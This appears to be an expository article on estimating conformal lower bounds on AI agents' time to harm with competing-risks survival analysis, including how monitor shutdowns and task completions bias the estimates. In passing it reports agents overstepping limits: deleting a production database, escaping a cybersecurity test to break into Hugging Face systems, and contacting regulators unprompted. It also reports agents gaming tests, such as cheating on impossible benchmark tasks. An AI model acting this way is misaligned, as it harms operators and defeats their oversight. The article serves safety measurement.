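# Competing risks and task completion in conformal time-to-harm prediction for AI agents

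## How agent episodes end and what a bound on time to harm promises

Time-to-harm prediction estimates, before an AI agent starts a task, how far it is likely to get before it does something harmful. An AI agent here is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a command line or a file editor, reads the result and chooses the next call. The prediction is usually a lower bound, a number of steps before which harm should occur only rarely. The methods come from two branches of statistics. Survival analysis, first developed to study patient deaths and machine failures, handles events that may not happen before observation ends. Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictive model into a bound with a stated error rate. Both are harder to apply to agents because many runs end in some way other than harm, after which harm can no longer occur.

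### One task, five endings

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the manual for a kit for building agents, describes a small job in which an agent fixes the failing tests in auth.ts. In its first turn, the agent runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the file and the tests. In the third turn, it edits the file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The loop ends with a short closing message from the agent.

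An *episode* is one such run, from its start to whatever ends it. A *step* is the unit of time within an episode, here a turn, and the *budget* is the largest number of steps the episode may take, set before it starts. The unit needs to be fixed in advance because software packages count turns differently. Anthropic's turn limit ignores turns without a tool call, so the closing message isn't counted. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), every generation by the model is a turn, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. The auth.ts episode is therefore three turns long under Anthropic's rule and four under Inspect's.

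Suppose the operator allows thirty turns. The episode can then end in five ways.

| Ending | In the auth.ts task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The agent finds a live database password and wipes the table of users to get the tests to pass | Terminal event |
| Completion | The tests pass and the agent reports back | Terminal event |
| Safe stop | The agent reports that the tests need a service it cannot reach, and leaves the job to a person | Terminal event |
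| Shutdown | An engineer sees a suspicious command and kills the run | Terminal event |
| Exhausted budget | Turn thirty passes with one test still failing | Censoring |

The division follows Bouke (2026), *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, where the harm is an effect outside the limits that the operator approved. The wiped table has a precedent in the deletion of a production database in July 2025, one of the 22 real incidents that Bouke compiled.

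If a permission check blocks an attempt at harm, the episode continues and the agent may try again. Time to harm is measured to the first harm, even if the agent goes on working afterwards. An attempt to stop counts as a safe stop only if it takes effect. In one of Bouke's incidents, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 issued a command to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, and none of the eight attempts counts as a safe stop.

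Harm, completion, safe stop and shutdown are *terminal events*, since each settles the outcome of the episode. The last three are also *competing events*, because once one of them happens, the harm can no longer happen in that episode. When the budget runs out, observation ends while the outcome is still undecided, which statisticians call *censoring*. If an episode is cut off after thirty turns, an observer can't know whether, with a limit of sixty, the agent might have repaired the last test at turn 34 or wiped the table at turn 41. Anthropic's kit lets the operator resume a session that has hit its limit, with everything the agent had read and done restored.

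When an agent finishes its task without causing harm, the episode has no later turns in which harm could occur. Its record is as complete as that of an episode that ended in a wiped table, with no harm time left unobserved. The usual convention gives such an episode an infinite harm time.

For an exhausted budget to count as censoring, Bouke requires that the limit be fixed by the design of the trial rather than depend on how the run is going. If an engineer lowers the limit halfway through because the agent has started looking for passwords, the episode has ended in a shutdown, even if it is logged as an exhausted budget.

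Logs often don't show clearly why an episode ended. Anthropic's Agent SDK clearly labels a run that hits its turn limit `error_max_turns`, but it uses `error_during_execution` for both a failed connection, which leaves the outcome unknown, and a cancelled request, which may be a shutdown. The loop ends whenever the model replies without calling a tool, so a reply that the job cannot be done would presumably be labeled `success`. The SDK has no label for harm. In Inspect, runs that hit a limit still receive a score, "nearly always as 'incorrect'", which groups them with wrong answers. Bouke reviewed 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that 79 did not distinguish an exhausted budget from failure, and only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome. Researchers who want to study time to harm from such records have to go back to the transcripts first.

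### Event times, hazards and survival

The basic tools are easiest to understand when an episode can end only in harm or when its budget runs out. Repeated sampling from a language model comes close to this case. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) give a model the same prompt repeatedly and count the responses until an auditing program flags one as unsafe or the sampling budget runs out.

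T is the *event time*, the step at which the harm occurs, and C is the *censoring time*, the step at which observation would stop even without harm. For each episode, the analyst sees the smaller of the two and knows which one it was. If the budget of thirty steps came first, the analyst knows only that T is larger than thirty. This is *right censoring*, and it can affect nearly all the data. Davidov and colleagues give the example of a model that produces an unsafe response once in a million tries, under a budget of ten tries per prompt.

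The *hazard* at step t is the probability that harm occurs at that step, given that it has not occurred before: h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t). The *survival function* is the probability of getting past step t without harm, S(t) = P(T > t). To get past step t an episode must get through every step up to it, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

If the hazard of harm is 1% at every step, the chance of harm within thirty steps is about 26%, because the survival probability is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74.

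Hazards of this kind can be measured on agents at scale. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 episodes of a game modelled on the marshmallow test for children, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of twenty steps or hold out for a larger one. The event was taking the small reward, and 14,025 agents took it. Those that held out to step 20 count as censored, though they arguably completed the task, since they collected the larger reward. Labelling them as censored does not distort the curves, because they all stop at the last step, where the curves end. In ordinary agent work, completions can come at any step, so it matters a great deal whether they are labelled as censored or completed.

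The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* is the standard way to estimate a survival function from censored records. At each step, it computes the share of episodes still running and under observation that got through the step without harm, and multiplies this by the shares from all earlier steps. An episode whose budget has run out counts in every step it went through and then drops out of the denominator. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* states that the number at risk is the previous number minus the events and the cases censored in between.

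Of ten hypothetical episodes, one has a budget of one step, two have a budget of two steps, and the other seven have a budget of three.

| Step | At risk | Harms | Share without harm | Estimated S(t) | Budget runs out after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.675 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.506 | – |

An estimated 51% of episodes get through three steps without harm. Counting the three censored episodes as harmless gives six of ten, or 60%, which is too high. Excluding them gives three of seven, or 43%, which is too low and ignores the steps they completed.

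The method treats a censored episode as if it had the same future as the episodes still running. This is fair for episodes cut off by a budget if the budget was set without regard to how the episode would go. Candès, Lei and Ren (2021), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, write this condition as T ⊥ C | X, which means that the event time T and the censoring time C are independent among cases with the same known features X, such as the type of task. Davidov and colleagues conclude that a budget may depend on the prompt but may not be adjusted in response to the agent's outputs. Recording a finished episode as censored assigns it a later risk of harm that it does not have, which biases the curve.

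### From a model's guess to a bound

A Kaplan–Meier curve describes a whole population of episodes, but an operator deciding how long to leave an agent alone with a particular job wants an estimate that depends on the job. Regression models give one, without a guarantee that it is right. Candès and colleagues tested several established methods on simulated survival data. The methods' bounds were supposed to hold 90% of the time, but most held less often than that in most settings.

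*Split conformal prediction* corrects such a model by checking it against cases it was not trained on. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general algorithm. The steps below apply it to a lower bound on time to harm, assuming for now that the harm time of every past episode is known.

1. Divide the past episodes at random into a training part and a *calibration sample* of n episodes. Fit any model to the training part. Let m(x) be the step at which it predicts harm for a task with features x.
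2. Give each calibration episode a score, V = m(X) − T, the prediction minus the outcome. A score of 12 means that harm came twelve steps earlier than predicted. A negative score means it came later.
3. Choose the tolerated error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new task, report the bound L(x) = m(x) − q.

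With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 12 and the model predicts harm at step 40 for a new task, the bound is step 28. A poor model makes large errors, so q is large and the bounds are earlier. This makes the bounds less useful, but it doesn't spoil the error rate, however poor the model is.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) proves in a few lines that this works. If the new episode is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The chance that it lands among the lowest 90, and so is no larger than q, is 90 in 100. Ties, which are common when time is measured in whole steps, can only raise this chance. If V ≤ q, then m(X) − T ≤ q, which rearranges to T ≥ m(X) − q, so the harm did not come before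 the bound. The n + 1 comes from counting the new episode in the ranking.

Small values of α require large calibration samples. The position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ must not exceed n, a condition that *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) calls feasibility. The minimum is 9 calibration episodes at α = 0.1, 99 at α = 0.01 and 999 at α = 0.001. At the minimum, q is the largest score, so a single episode determines every bound. With fewer episodes there is no usable threshold, and the only safe bound is the trivial one, the start of the episode.

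### What the bound promises

Candès and colleagues call a lower bound calibrated if

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability runs over both the data that produced the bound and a new case. The left-hand side is the *coverage*, the share of new cases for which the bound is correct. At α = 0.1 an operator who computes a bound for each of many new episodes should find that harm comes too early in at most about one in ten.

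This is *marginal* coverage, an average over all possible episodes. It does not mean that the auth.ts job has a 90% chance of reaching step 28 unharmed. Suppose four fifths of an agent's work is routine repair and one fifth is moving databases. If the bounds hold in 97.5% of the repairs and 60% of the database jobs, overall coverage is exactly 90%, as promised, but someone who only moves databases will see the bounds fail four times in ten. Calibrating separately for each kind of task fixes this, but it requires a large enough sample of each.

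The average is also taken over calibration samples, but an operator has only one. With 99 episodes and no ties, coverage varies between samples around 0.90, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Davidov and colleagues therefore seek a stricter guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the resulting bound will have the stated coverage in future. This guarantee still applies to future prompts taken together, not to each prompt individually.

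Coverage also does not measure whether a bound is useful. A bound of zero steps for every task is never wrong. Candès and colleagues note that a low bound means either that the risk is high or that there is little data on similar cases, and one cannot tell which from the bound alone.

### When new episodes differ from the old

The ranking argument requires the old and new episodes to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any pattern in the data. Episodes drawn independently from one fixed population are exchangeable. The requirement doesn't restrict how steps within an episode depend on each other. Davidov and colleagues allow each response to depend on the earlier ones in any way, as long as the prompts are independent draws from one distribution.

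Repeated runs of a few tasks can break the requirement without anyone noticing. If 99 episodes come from running each of three tasks 33 times, they contain much less information about a fourth task than episodes from 99 different tasks would, because runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites figures from Nguyen and Fithian on data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. In those data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one agent on one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

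Updating the model is the most obvious way to break the coverage guarantee, and accuracy may barely change when this happens. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained language models further on one task after another and kept the old conformal threshold. In the worst case, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. In a smaller model, changes in accuracy accounted for 18% of the variation in lost coverage, while shifts in the score distribution accounted for 89%.

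Changing how a model runs can make its calibration unreliable, even if the model itself is unchanged. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied the temperature, which sets how sharply a model favours its likeliest answers, and the numerical precision of its weights. On one benchmark, with a target coverage of 0.90, eight small models averaged 0.902 when calibration and use had the same settings and 0.639 when they did not. In other combinations, the loss was mild or coverage was too high. Seeing other agents' answers can also reduce coverage. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a model calibrated on its own went from 90% coverage to 74% when it was shown the answers of other agents that all gave the same wrong answer.

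These three experiments concern answers to mostly multiple-choice questions, so their figures do not carry over to time to harm. The mechanism still applies, because a threshold taken from one distribution of scores carries no guarantee for another. If the new model does harm later than the old one on every kind of task, the old lower bound remains valid but is too cautious. However, an operator cannot know that harm comes later without running new episodes.

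The mix of tasks can also shift. In the example of repairs and database jobs, doubling the share of database jobs to two fifths lowers coverage from 90% to 82.5%, even if the agent doesn't change. Zhao also found, in four experiments on two open models, that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. An agent that knows how many attempts it has left may behave differently as they run out, and Bouke warns that hazards estimated under one budget of attempts then do not transfer to another.

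The remedy is to calibrate again under the new conditions. This took Shihab and colleagues little work. On their hardest sequence of tasks, coverage had fallen by 33 points with the old threshold, and new thresholds from 200 held-out cases per task, scored by the current model, reduced the loss to under two points. Those cases were questions with known answers, which a new model can score again in minutes. An old episode cannot be scored again in this way, because its time to harm depends on the agent that ran it, so each new version of the agent needs a calibration sample of its own episodes.

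## What goes wrong when completion or shutdown is recorded as censoring

Recalibration can adjust a bound for a new model or a new mix of tasks, but it can't correct mislabeled episodes. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) report in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* that analysts in medical research often pick one event and label every other ending as censored. Whether that is a mistake for agents depends on what "the risk of harm by step 50" means. The phrase can mean at least three things, and a finished episode counts as censored under only one of them.

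### Three risks of harm

Let U be the step at which an episode ends, and let J be what ended it, which can be completion, a safe stop, a shutdown or some kind of harm. The *cause-specific harm time* T equals U if the harm in question ended the episode, and infinity otherwise.

| Target | Formula | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence | P(U ≤ t, J = harm), which equals P(T ≤ t) | How much harm to expect if the agent keeps working as it does now, monitor included |
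| Hypothetical risk | P(T⁰ ≤ t), where T⁰ is the step at which harm would come if nothing else could end the episode first | Whether the agent can do without its monitor, or which episodes need one most |
| Composite risk | P(U ≤ t, J = any kind of harm) | Whether the total of all incidents is tolerable |

The *cumulative incidence* of harm is the share of episodes that reach harm by a given time. *Competing risks*, a set of lecture notes by Breheny, estimates for a cancer study that five years after diagnosis 13% of the patients will have died of the cancer, 56% will have died of something else, and 31% will be alive. These figures add up to 100% and describe patients who can die of any cause. The *hypothetical risk* is the share of patients who would have died of the cancer by then if nothing else could kill them. For an agent, it is the share of episodes that would have reached harm if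 the agent had never finished, given up or been stopped.

The *composite risk* combines different kinds of harm, such as a wiped table and a leaked password. It is the sum of their cumulative incidences, since only one event can end an episode. Completions and shutdowns are still treated as competing events.

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a competing event is a form of censoring. In *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) argue that the answer depends on the quantity being estimated. They define a censoring event as one that leaves later values of the outcome of interest unknown. By this definition, completion is censoring when estimating the hypothetical risk, because we don't know what the agent would have done next, but not when estimating the cumulative incidence, because we know that no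 harm followed in that episode.

### Two hazards of harm

The *cause-specific hazard* of harm is the probability that an episode still running ends in harm at the next step:

h_harm(t) = P(U = t, J = harm | U ≥ t).

Completion, safe stop and shutdown each have a hazard of the same form, and h(t) is the sum of them all. For an episode to end in harm at step s, it must first get through s − 1 steps with no ending of any kind. Adding up over the steps gives the cumulative incidence,

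F(t) = Σ h_harm(s) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(s − 1)), summed over s = 1, …, t.

Bouke writes the same formula for agents. The Aalen–Johansen estimator computes it from logs.

The incidence of harm depends on the hazards of all the possible endings, so it can change even when the hazard of harm does not. Sierra and colleagues illustrate this with a cancer therapy that raises the risk of a fatal heart attack but has no effect on the cancer. Fewer patients die of cancer because more die of heart attacks first.

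Something similar may explain a well-known result on agents. In ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, an agent can pass only by cheating. Bouke cites its finding that GPT-5 cheated in 54% of the tasks on one part of the benchmark, but in only 9% when it had the option of flagging a task for a human. We can't tell from a rate for the whole episode whether the option ended many episodes before the agent cheated or made the agent less inclined to cheat at each attempt.

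The *subdistribution hazard* is the other common choice. It is P(T = t | T ≥ t), the ordinary hazard formula applied to the cause-specific harm time. Episodes that finish without harm have T equal to infinity, so they satisfy T ≥ t and stay in the denominator at every step. Breheny explains that keeping them there is the main conceptual difference between the regression model that Fine and Gray introduced in 1999 and regression on cause-specific hazards, which drops an episode from the denominator once anything has ended it.

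Suppose an agent has a harm hazard of 0.01 and a completion hazard of 0.09 at every step, and episodes end in no other way. Of 1,000 episodes, about 387 are still running at the start of step 10, and 3.9 of them end in harm at that step. The cause-specific hazard is 3.9/387, or 1%. The subdistribution hazard divides the same 3.9 by the 939 episodes that have not already ended in harm, including those already completed, which gives 0.41%. By step 50 the subdistribution hazard has dropped to 0.006% because very few episodes are still running, but the agent is no safer while it works, and the cause-specific hazard is still 1%.

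The subdistribution hazard gives the cumulative incidence, F(t), without a model of completion. As with a single event, F(t) is one minus the product of (1 − hazard) over the steps. But the regression coefficients for this hazard combine effects on harm with effects on completion. Breheny warns that if a feature of the task raises the hazard of completion and doesn't change the hazard of harm, it gets a negative coefficient for harm. A reader might wrongly conclude that the feature makes the agent more careful.

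*Standard and competing risk analysis of the effect of albuminuria*, a study of deaths among people with type 2 diabetes, recommends cause-specific hazard ratios for research into causes and subdistribution hazard ratios for measuring the burden of disease. Young and colleagues go further and argue that comparisons of hazards have no causal meaning in general, because the hazard at any given time covers only the cases that have lasted until that time. If a new version of an agent wrecks the riskiest jobs at step 2 and the old version wrecks them at step 20, the new version will have the lower hazard at step 20 because only its safer jobs are left. Risks counted from the start of the episode avoid this problem.

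### Completions as censoring: too much caution

For the agent with a harm hazard of 0.01 and a completion hazard of 0.09, the sum in F(t) simplifies to (0.01/0.10) × (1 − 0.90ᵗ). A Kaplan–Meier analysis that treats completions as censored uses only the harm hazard and gives 1 − 0.99ᵗ.

| By step | Episodes still running | Harm, completions censored | Harm, cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
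| 10 | 34.9% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 18.2% | 8.8% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39.5% | 9.95% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 63.4% | 10.0% |

By step 50, the censoring analysis overestimates harm, giving four times the actual share of episodes that end in harm. Nearly all episodes have ended by then, but the estimate keeps rising toward 100%. The cumulative incidence levels off at 10%, the harm hazard's share of the total hazard. Bouke derives this limit for any constant hazards.

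The lower bound is one more than the last step by which harm is still within the tolerated rate α.

| Error rate α | Lower bound, completions censored | Lower bound, cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 11 | infinity |

At α = 0.09, harm comes before step 10 in only 6.1% of episodes, so the bound of 10 stays well within the 9% allowed. But it requires more supervision than a higher bound would. If a person takes over whenever an episode reaches its bound, a bound of 10 interrupts 39% of episodes, compared with 11% for a bound of 22.

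The infinite bound is correct but can easily mislead. It means that at least 90% of episodes never end in this harm, but one in ten still does. The bound is also very sensitive to the harm hazard. If the hazard were 0.011 instead of 0.010, harm would eventually reach 10.9% of episodes and the bound would be 24. Distinguishing those two hazards using real logs would take a great many episodes.

Censoring the competing events never underestimates the cumulative incidence of harm, because it multiplies the same harm hazards by a larger surviving share. The overestimate grows with the number of competing events. Sierra and colleagues cite a suggested threshold of about 10% for when these events start to matter, and they tested their models on five medical datasets in which between 10% and 39% of patients had one. A competent agent completes most of its episodes, so the overestimate should be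 larger than in medicine, and it carries over to any prediction set built on the same figures.

### Shutdowns as censoring: too little

Suppose 1,000 episodes run under a monitor, and 100 of them would cause harm at step 10 if left running. The monitor flags 80 of these and shuts them down at step 5. The other 900 episodes run past step 10 and finish without harm.

If the analyst records the shutdowns as censored, 920 episodes are at risk at step 10 and 20 of them end in harm, so the estimate is 20/920, or 2.2%. This is close to the cumulative incidence of harm with the monitor running, which is 20/1,000, or 2.0%. But analysts usually censor shutdowns to estimate how often the agent would cause harm without them, and that rate would be 10%.

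At α = 0.05, the harm rate estimated by the censoring analysis never reaches the tolerated rate, so the bound is infinite. The correct bound for the unmonitored agent is step 10. An operator who trusts the infinite bound and switches the monitor off will expect about 22 harms in the next thousand episodes, but 100 will occur.

A monitor that stopped episodes at random would not bias the estimate. Of 80 episodes stopped at random, about 8 would have been heading for harm, leaving about 92 harms among 920 episodes, or 10%. The bias arises because the monitor selectively stops episodes that are heading for harm, and it grows as the monitor gets better at identifying them. If the monitor had caught all 100, the estimate would be 0/900, and the log would contain no evidence that the monitor was needed. Safe stops can produce the same bias if an agent tends to hand over to a person when it is running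 out of legitimate things to try.

### What first endings cannot reveal

The censoring analysis gives the right hypothetical risk if completion and shutdown carry no information about harm beyond what the known features of the task already show. This is the condition T ⊥ C | X from the previous section, with the harm time T⁰ in place of T. A budget fixed in advance meets this condition, but an agent's completion time is not fixed in advance. A good monitor violates the condition by design, because it shuts the agent down when it detects signs of coming harm.

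Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that the condition cannot be tested on logs that contain only the time and cause of each ending. In his model, each case has one potential time for every cause, and the observer sees only the earliest. Whatever the true relation between the potential times, there is a set of *independent* times that produces exactly the same records. The proof constructs these times by taking the cause-specific hazards from the records and treating each as the hazard that would apply if its cause acted alone. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit perfectly and still be wrong, and Tsiatis cautions against the satisfaction that researchers of his day took in such a fit.

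He adds an example with two diseases whose potential times depend on each other. For one choice of constants, 37% of animals would survive to age 10 if the first disease were the only risk. The calculation that assumes independence gives 14%, even with unlimited data and no arithmetic errors.

The records limit the hypothetical risk of harm by step t to a range. Its lower bound is the cumulative incidence of harm, and its upper bound is that figure plus the cumulative incidence of the endings assumed not to occur. The risk equals the lower bound if none of the episodes that ended in those ways would have come to harm by step t, and the upper bound if all of them would have. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit Peterson with these bounds, which are the sharpest possible at any single point in time.

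In the monitor example, hypothetically removing only the shutdowns gives a range of 2% to 10% at step 10. The true value is at the top of that range, and the censoring estimate of 2.2% is near the bottom. For Breheny's cancer patients, the range at five years is 13% to 69%. For the agent with hazards of 0.01 and 0.09, the range at step 50 is 9.95% to 99.5%, which is too wide to be useful.

Narrowing the range requires assumptions or other data. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which known features of each case overcome Tsiatis's result. These conditions hold only within certain families of models, which specify how the features affect the times, so the approach still requires an untestable assumption, now about the form of the model.

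Transcripts record what happens during an episode as well as the features known at its start. Young and colleagues allow the condition to hold among cases with the same *measured history*, and then estimate the hypothetical risk by giving extra weight to the cases that continued. If a monitor reacts only to logged commands, episodes that continued after the same commands can represent the ones it stopped. Young and colleagues also require that cases with any given history have some chance of continuing. A monitor that shuts down every episode above a fixed alarm score violates this requirement, because no comparable episodes continue. Letting episodes continue after a random share of alarms, in a sandbox where harm has no real effect, would supply the missing episodes.

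### Tasks that cannot be finished

For completions, the most likely reason the condition would fail is that some tasks have no solution. An agent given such a task can't finish it, so it remains at risk until something else ends the episode, and being blocked from a legitimate route may lead it to try an illegitimate one. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) describes the general problem as competing events with unobserved common causes. Here the common cause is that the task is infeasible, which often goes unrecorded. In six of Bouke's 22 incidents, the agent could not complete the task within its limits, and in another nine the reports don't make clear whether it could.

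In the largest of these incidents, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in 2026 and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The experts who built the test suspected that a few of its tasks were impossible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models had come to the same conclusion and that this appears to have motivated them to cheat.

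There were 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The agents improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Bouke divides 0.93/198 by 0.07/700 and finds that never-solved tasks were about 47 times as likely as the others to come up on the board. This ratio is per task, not per step, so it isn't a ratio of hazards. Some of the excess may arise because agents spend longer on unsolved tasks. Posting on a forbidden message board is also much less serious than a break-in. Still, a factor of 47 makes it very hard to believe that completion and harm are unrelated.

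Suppose that 800 of 1,000 episodes have feasible tasks and finish at step 5 without harm. The other 200 have impossible tasks, and 50 of them end in harm at step 10. Censoring the completions gives an estimated risk of 50/200, or 25%, although only 5% of all episodes ended in harm. The analysis is meant to estimate the hypothetical risk if episodes continued past completion, but the log doesn't show what would have happened in the 800 that finished. If they would have stayed harmless with more work of the same kind, the hypothetical risk is also 5%, and the estimate is five times too high. If they would have come to harm at the same rate as the impossible tasks, 25% is correct.

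*Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis* simulates this bias in two virtual dialysis centres whose patients had the same characteristics and probability of death. Only one centre offered kidney transplants. With patients censored at transplant, the estimated probability of death was significantly higher in that centre in each of 100 simulations. Most of the 131 patients who left for a transplant would have lived long on dialysis. Of their 131 counterparts in the other centre, 105 stayed on dialysis for more than five years.

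Censoring the safest cases raises the estimated risk of harm, while censoring the most dangerous ones lowers it. A log with both completions and shutdowns may contain both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Unlike a patient, an agent can be run on the same task again. Zhao shows that data with one run per task can't distinguish differences between tasks from a hazard that changes within a task, but that pairs of runs can if the runs are independent given the task and the model of difficulty holds. Zhao's data record only success and failure, but the idea should extend to harm. If the tasks that one run fails to finish are also the tasks on which another run does harm, then non-completion and harm are linked through the task. Repeated runs would not reveal a link created by a monitor that reacts to events within a single run.

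### Which target to use

The cumulative incidence is the natural choice for an operator who plans to keep the agent, its tasks and its monitor unchanged. It needs no assumption about what would have happened after a completion or a shutdown. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* prefers it for this reason, calling the independence of competing events "untestable and unjustifiable".

Anything that ends episodes early can lower the incidence of harm. Young and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents all deaths from prostate cancer by immediately killing every patient through heart disease. Similarly, a monitor that shuts down every episode at the first step would prevent harm by stopping the agent from doing its task. Reports need to include the incidences of completion and shutdown alongside the incidence of harm, because otherwise a useless agent will look safe.

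The case for estimating the hypothetical risk is clearest when the estimate decides who gets help. *Excluding Ascites From the GEMA‐Na Score Does Not Impact Outcome Predictions* censors liver patients at transplant because the score is meant to predict death without a transplant. A patient who is sure to receive a liver next week has little chance of dying on the waiting list, but should not be moved down the list for that reason. The same problem arises if an operator assigns human reviewers to agents by cumulative incidence, because episodes that reviewers usually rescue will look safe and lose their reviewers. This is a good reason to estimate the hypothetical risk, but the shutdowns are still informative when they are treated as censoring.

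It also matters whether the analyst assumes away shutdown or completion. An operator can remove a monitor, so "harm without shutdowns" describes a situation that could occur. In a sandbox, the monitor can log its alarms without acting on them, and the analyst can watch what follows. In the example above, the analyst would then observe all 100 harms.

"Harm if the agent never finished" is much harder to interpret. Young and colleagues discuss a parallel in hospital-acquired infections, where discharge is the competing event. A hospital could keep some patients longer, but none would keep everyone who has recovered, and there are hardly any such patients to learn from. Likewise, it is unclear what an agent is supposed to be doing after all the tests in auth.ts have passed. For most plans to reduce supervision, the sensible target removes shutdowns but leaves completions in place.

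When a sandbox run isn't possible, Peterson's upper limit gives a cautious substitute, which is to count every shutdown as a harm at the step where it occurred. In the monitor example, this puts the probability of harm at 8% by step 5 and 10% by step 10. At α = 0.05 the bound is step 5, which is earlier than the correct step 10 but safe. The substitute can't understate the risk of harm for the mixed target, provided that the agent behaves the same with and without the monitor up to the moment of shutdown. That condition may not hold if the agent knows about the monitor.

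The composite risk suits an operator with a single limit on incidents of any kind. When harms are counted separately, one harm can lower the count of another by ending the episode first. If a leaked password ends an episode at step 4, the agent never wipes the table it would have wiped at step 9, so wiping looks rarer than it would without leaks. The composite avoids this because the episode counts as harmful either way.

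A composite outcome hides the differences between harms. It gives its components equal weight, as *Multistate models as a framework for estimand specification in clinical trials* (2022) points out, so a leaked test password counts as much as a destroyed production database. Opposite changes in the components can also cancel out. In a trial of oestrogen therapy that Young and colleagues reanalyse, 26 of 125 treated patients died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes, compared with 35 and 54 of the 127 patients on placebo. Each group had 89 deaths, so a composite would show almost no difference between them, even though the treatment may prevent cancer deaths. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* recommends also analysing each component separately, which for agents requires logs that record what kind of harm ended the episode.

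## Estimating the chance of each ending from agent logs

The cumulative incidence of harm depends on how often episodes end in other ways, so estimating it requires modeling all the endings together. Bouke does this for agents by treating each attempt within an episode as a step and giving each ending its own hazard.

### Four endings that compete at each attempt

At each attempt, an episode that is still running ends in completion with probability s, in a safe stop with probability g, in an effect outside the operator's approved limits with probability e, or in a shutdown with probability d. These four probabilities sum to h, and the episode continues to the next attempt with probability 1 − h. Anything that fits none of these, such as an unverified claim to have finished, gets a separate label.

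An out-of-scope effect is only one operational definition of harm. An auditor can check for it by comparing an action against a list of permitted resources, without guessing at the agent's intentions. But the definition misses damage done within the agent's limits, such as ruining a table it was allowed to edit, and includes harmless actions outside them, such as leaving a stray file in the wrong folder. In one test, a Claude 4 model contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative. Bouke counts this as an out-of-scope effect because the operator hadn't approved it, whether or not it was the right thing to do. An operator concerned about a different harm can replace e with the hazard of that harm.

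The cumulative incidence by budget K, or F(K), is the sum from the previous section with e as the hazard of harm. If the hazards are the same at every attempt, the sum simplifies to

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

The term in square brackets is the share of episodes that have ended in any way by attempt K, and e/h is the share of those endings that are harm. The chance of harm depends on both. Bouke compares two agents that are each as likely to cause harm as to finish. The first has a hazard of 0.01 for each ending, and the second has a hazard of 0.10 for each. Within ten attempts, the first causes harm in about 9% of episodes and the second in about 45%.

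If the task is impossible, s is zero and the incidence of harm approaches e/(e + g + d) as the budget grows. Harm is then certain in the long run only if the agent never stops safely and nobody shuts it down. Agents differ a lot in how readily they stop. FeasiGen, a benchmark that Bouke cites, removes a tool that the task needs. On 1,036 such tasks, nine models wrongly carried on 23.5% to 73.9% of the time, depending on the model.

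### The largest budget for a given risk

An operator can also turn the formula around and ask how many attempts to allow if harm may occur in at most a share ε of episodes. With constant hazards the answer is

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

If ε is at least e/h, there is no limit, because even an endless episode stays within the tolerance. The same calculation gives the lower bound on time to harm, which is K + 1 steps.

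The agent in the previous section has a harm hazard of 0.01 and a completion hazard of 0.09, so a tolerance of 5% allows six attempts. The table shows how that number changes when only one hazard changes.

| Change | e | h | Harm in the long run | Completion in the long run | Largest budget at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.100 | 10% | 90% | 6 |
| Harm hazard halved | 0.005 | 0.095 | 5.3% | 94.7% | 30 |
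| Safe-stop hazard of 0.05 added | 0.010 | 0.150 | 6.7% | 60% | 8 |
| Safe-stop hazard of 0.10 added | 0.010 | 0.200 | 5% | 45% | No limit |

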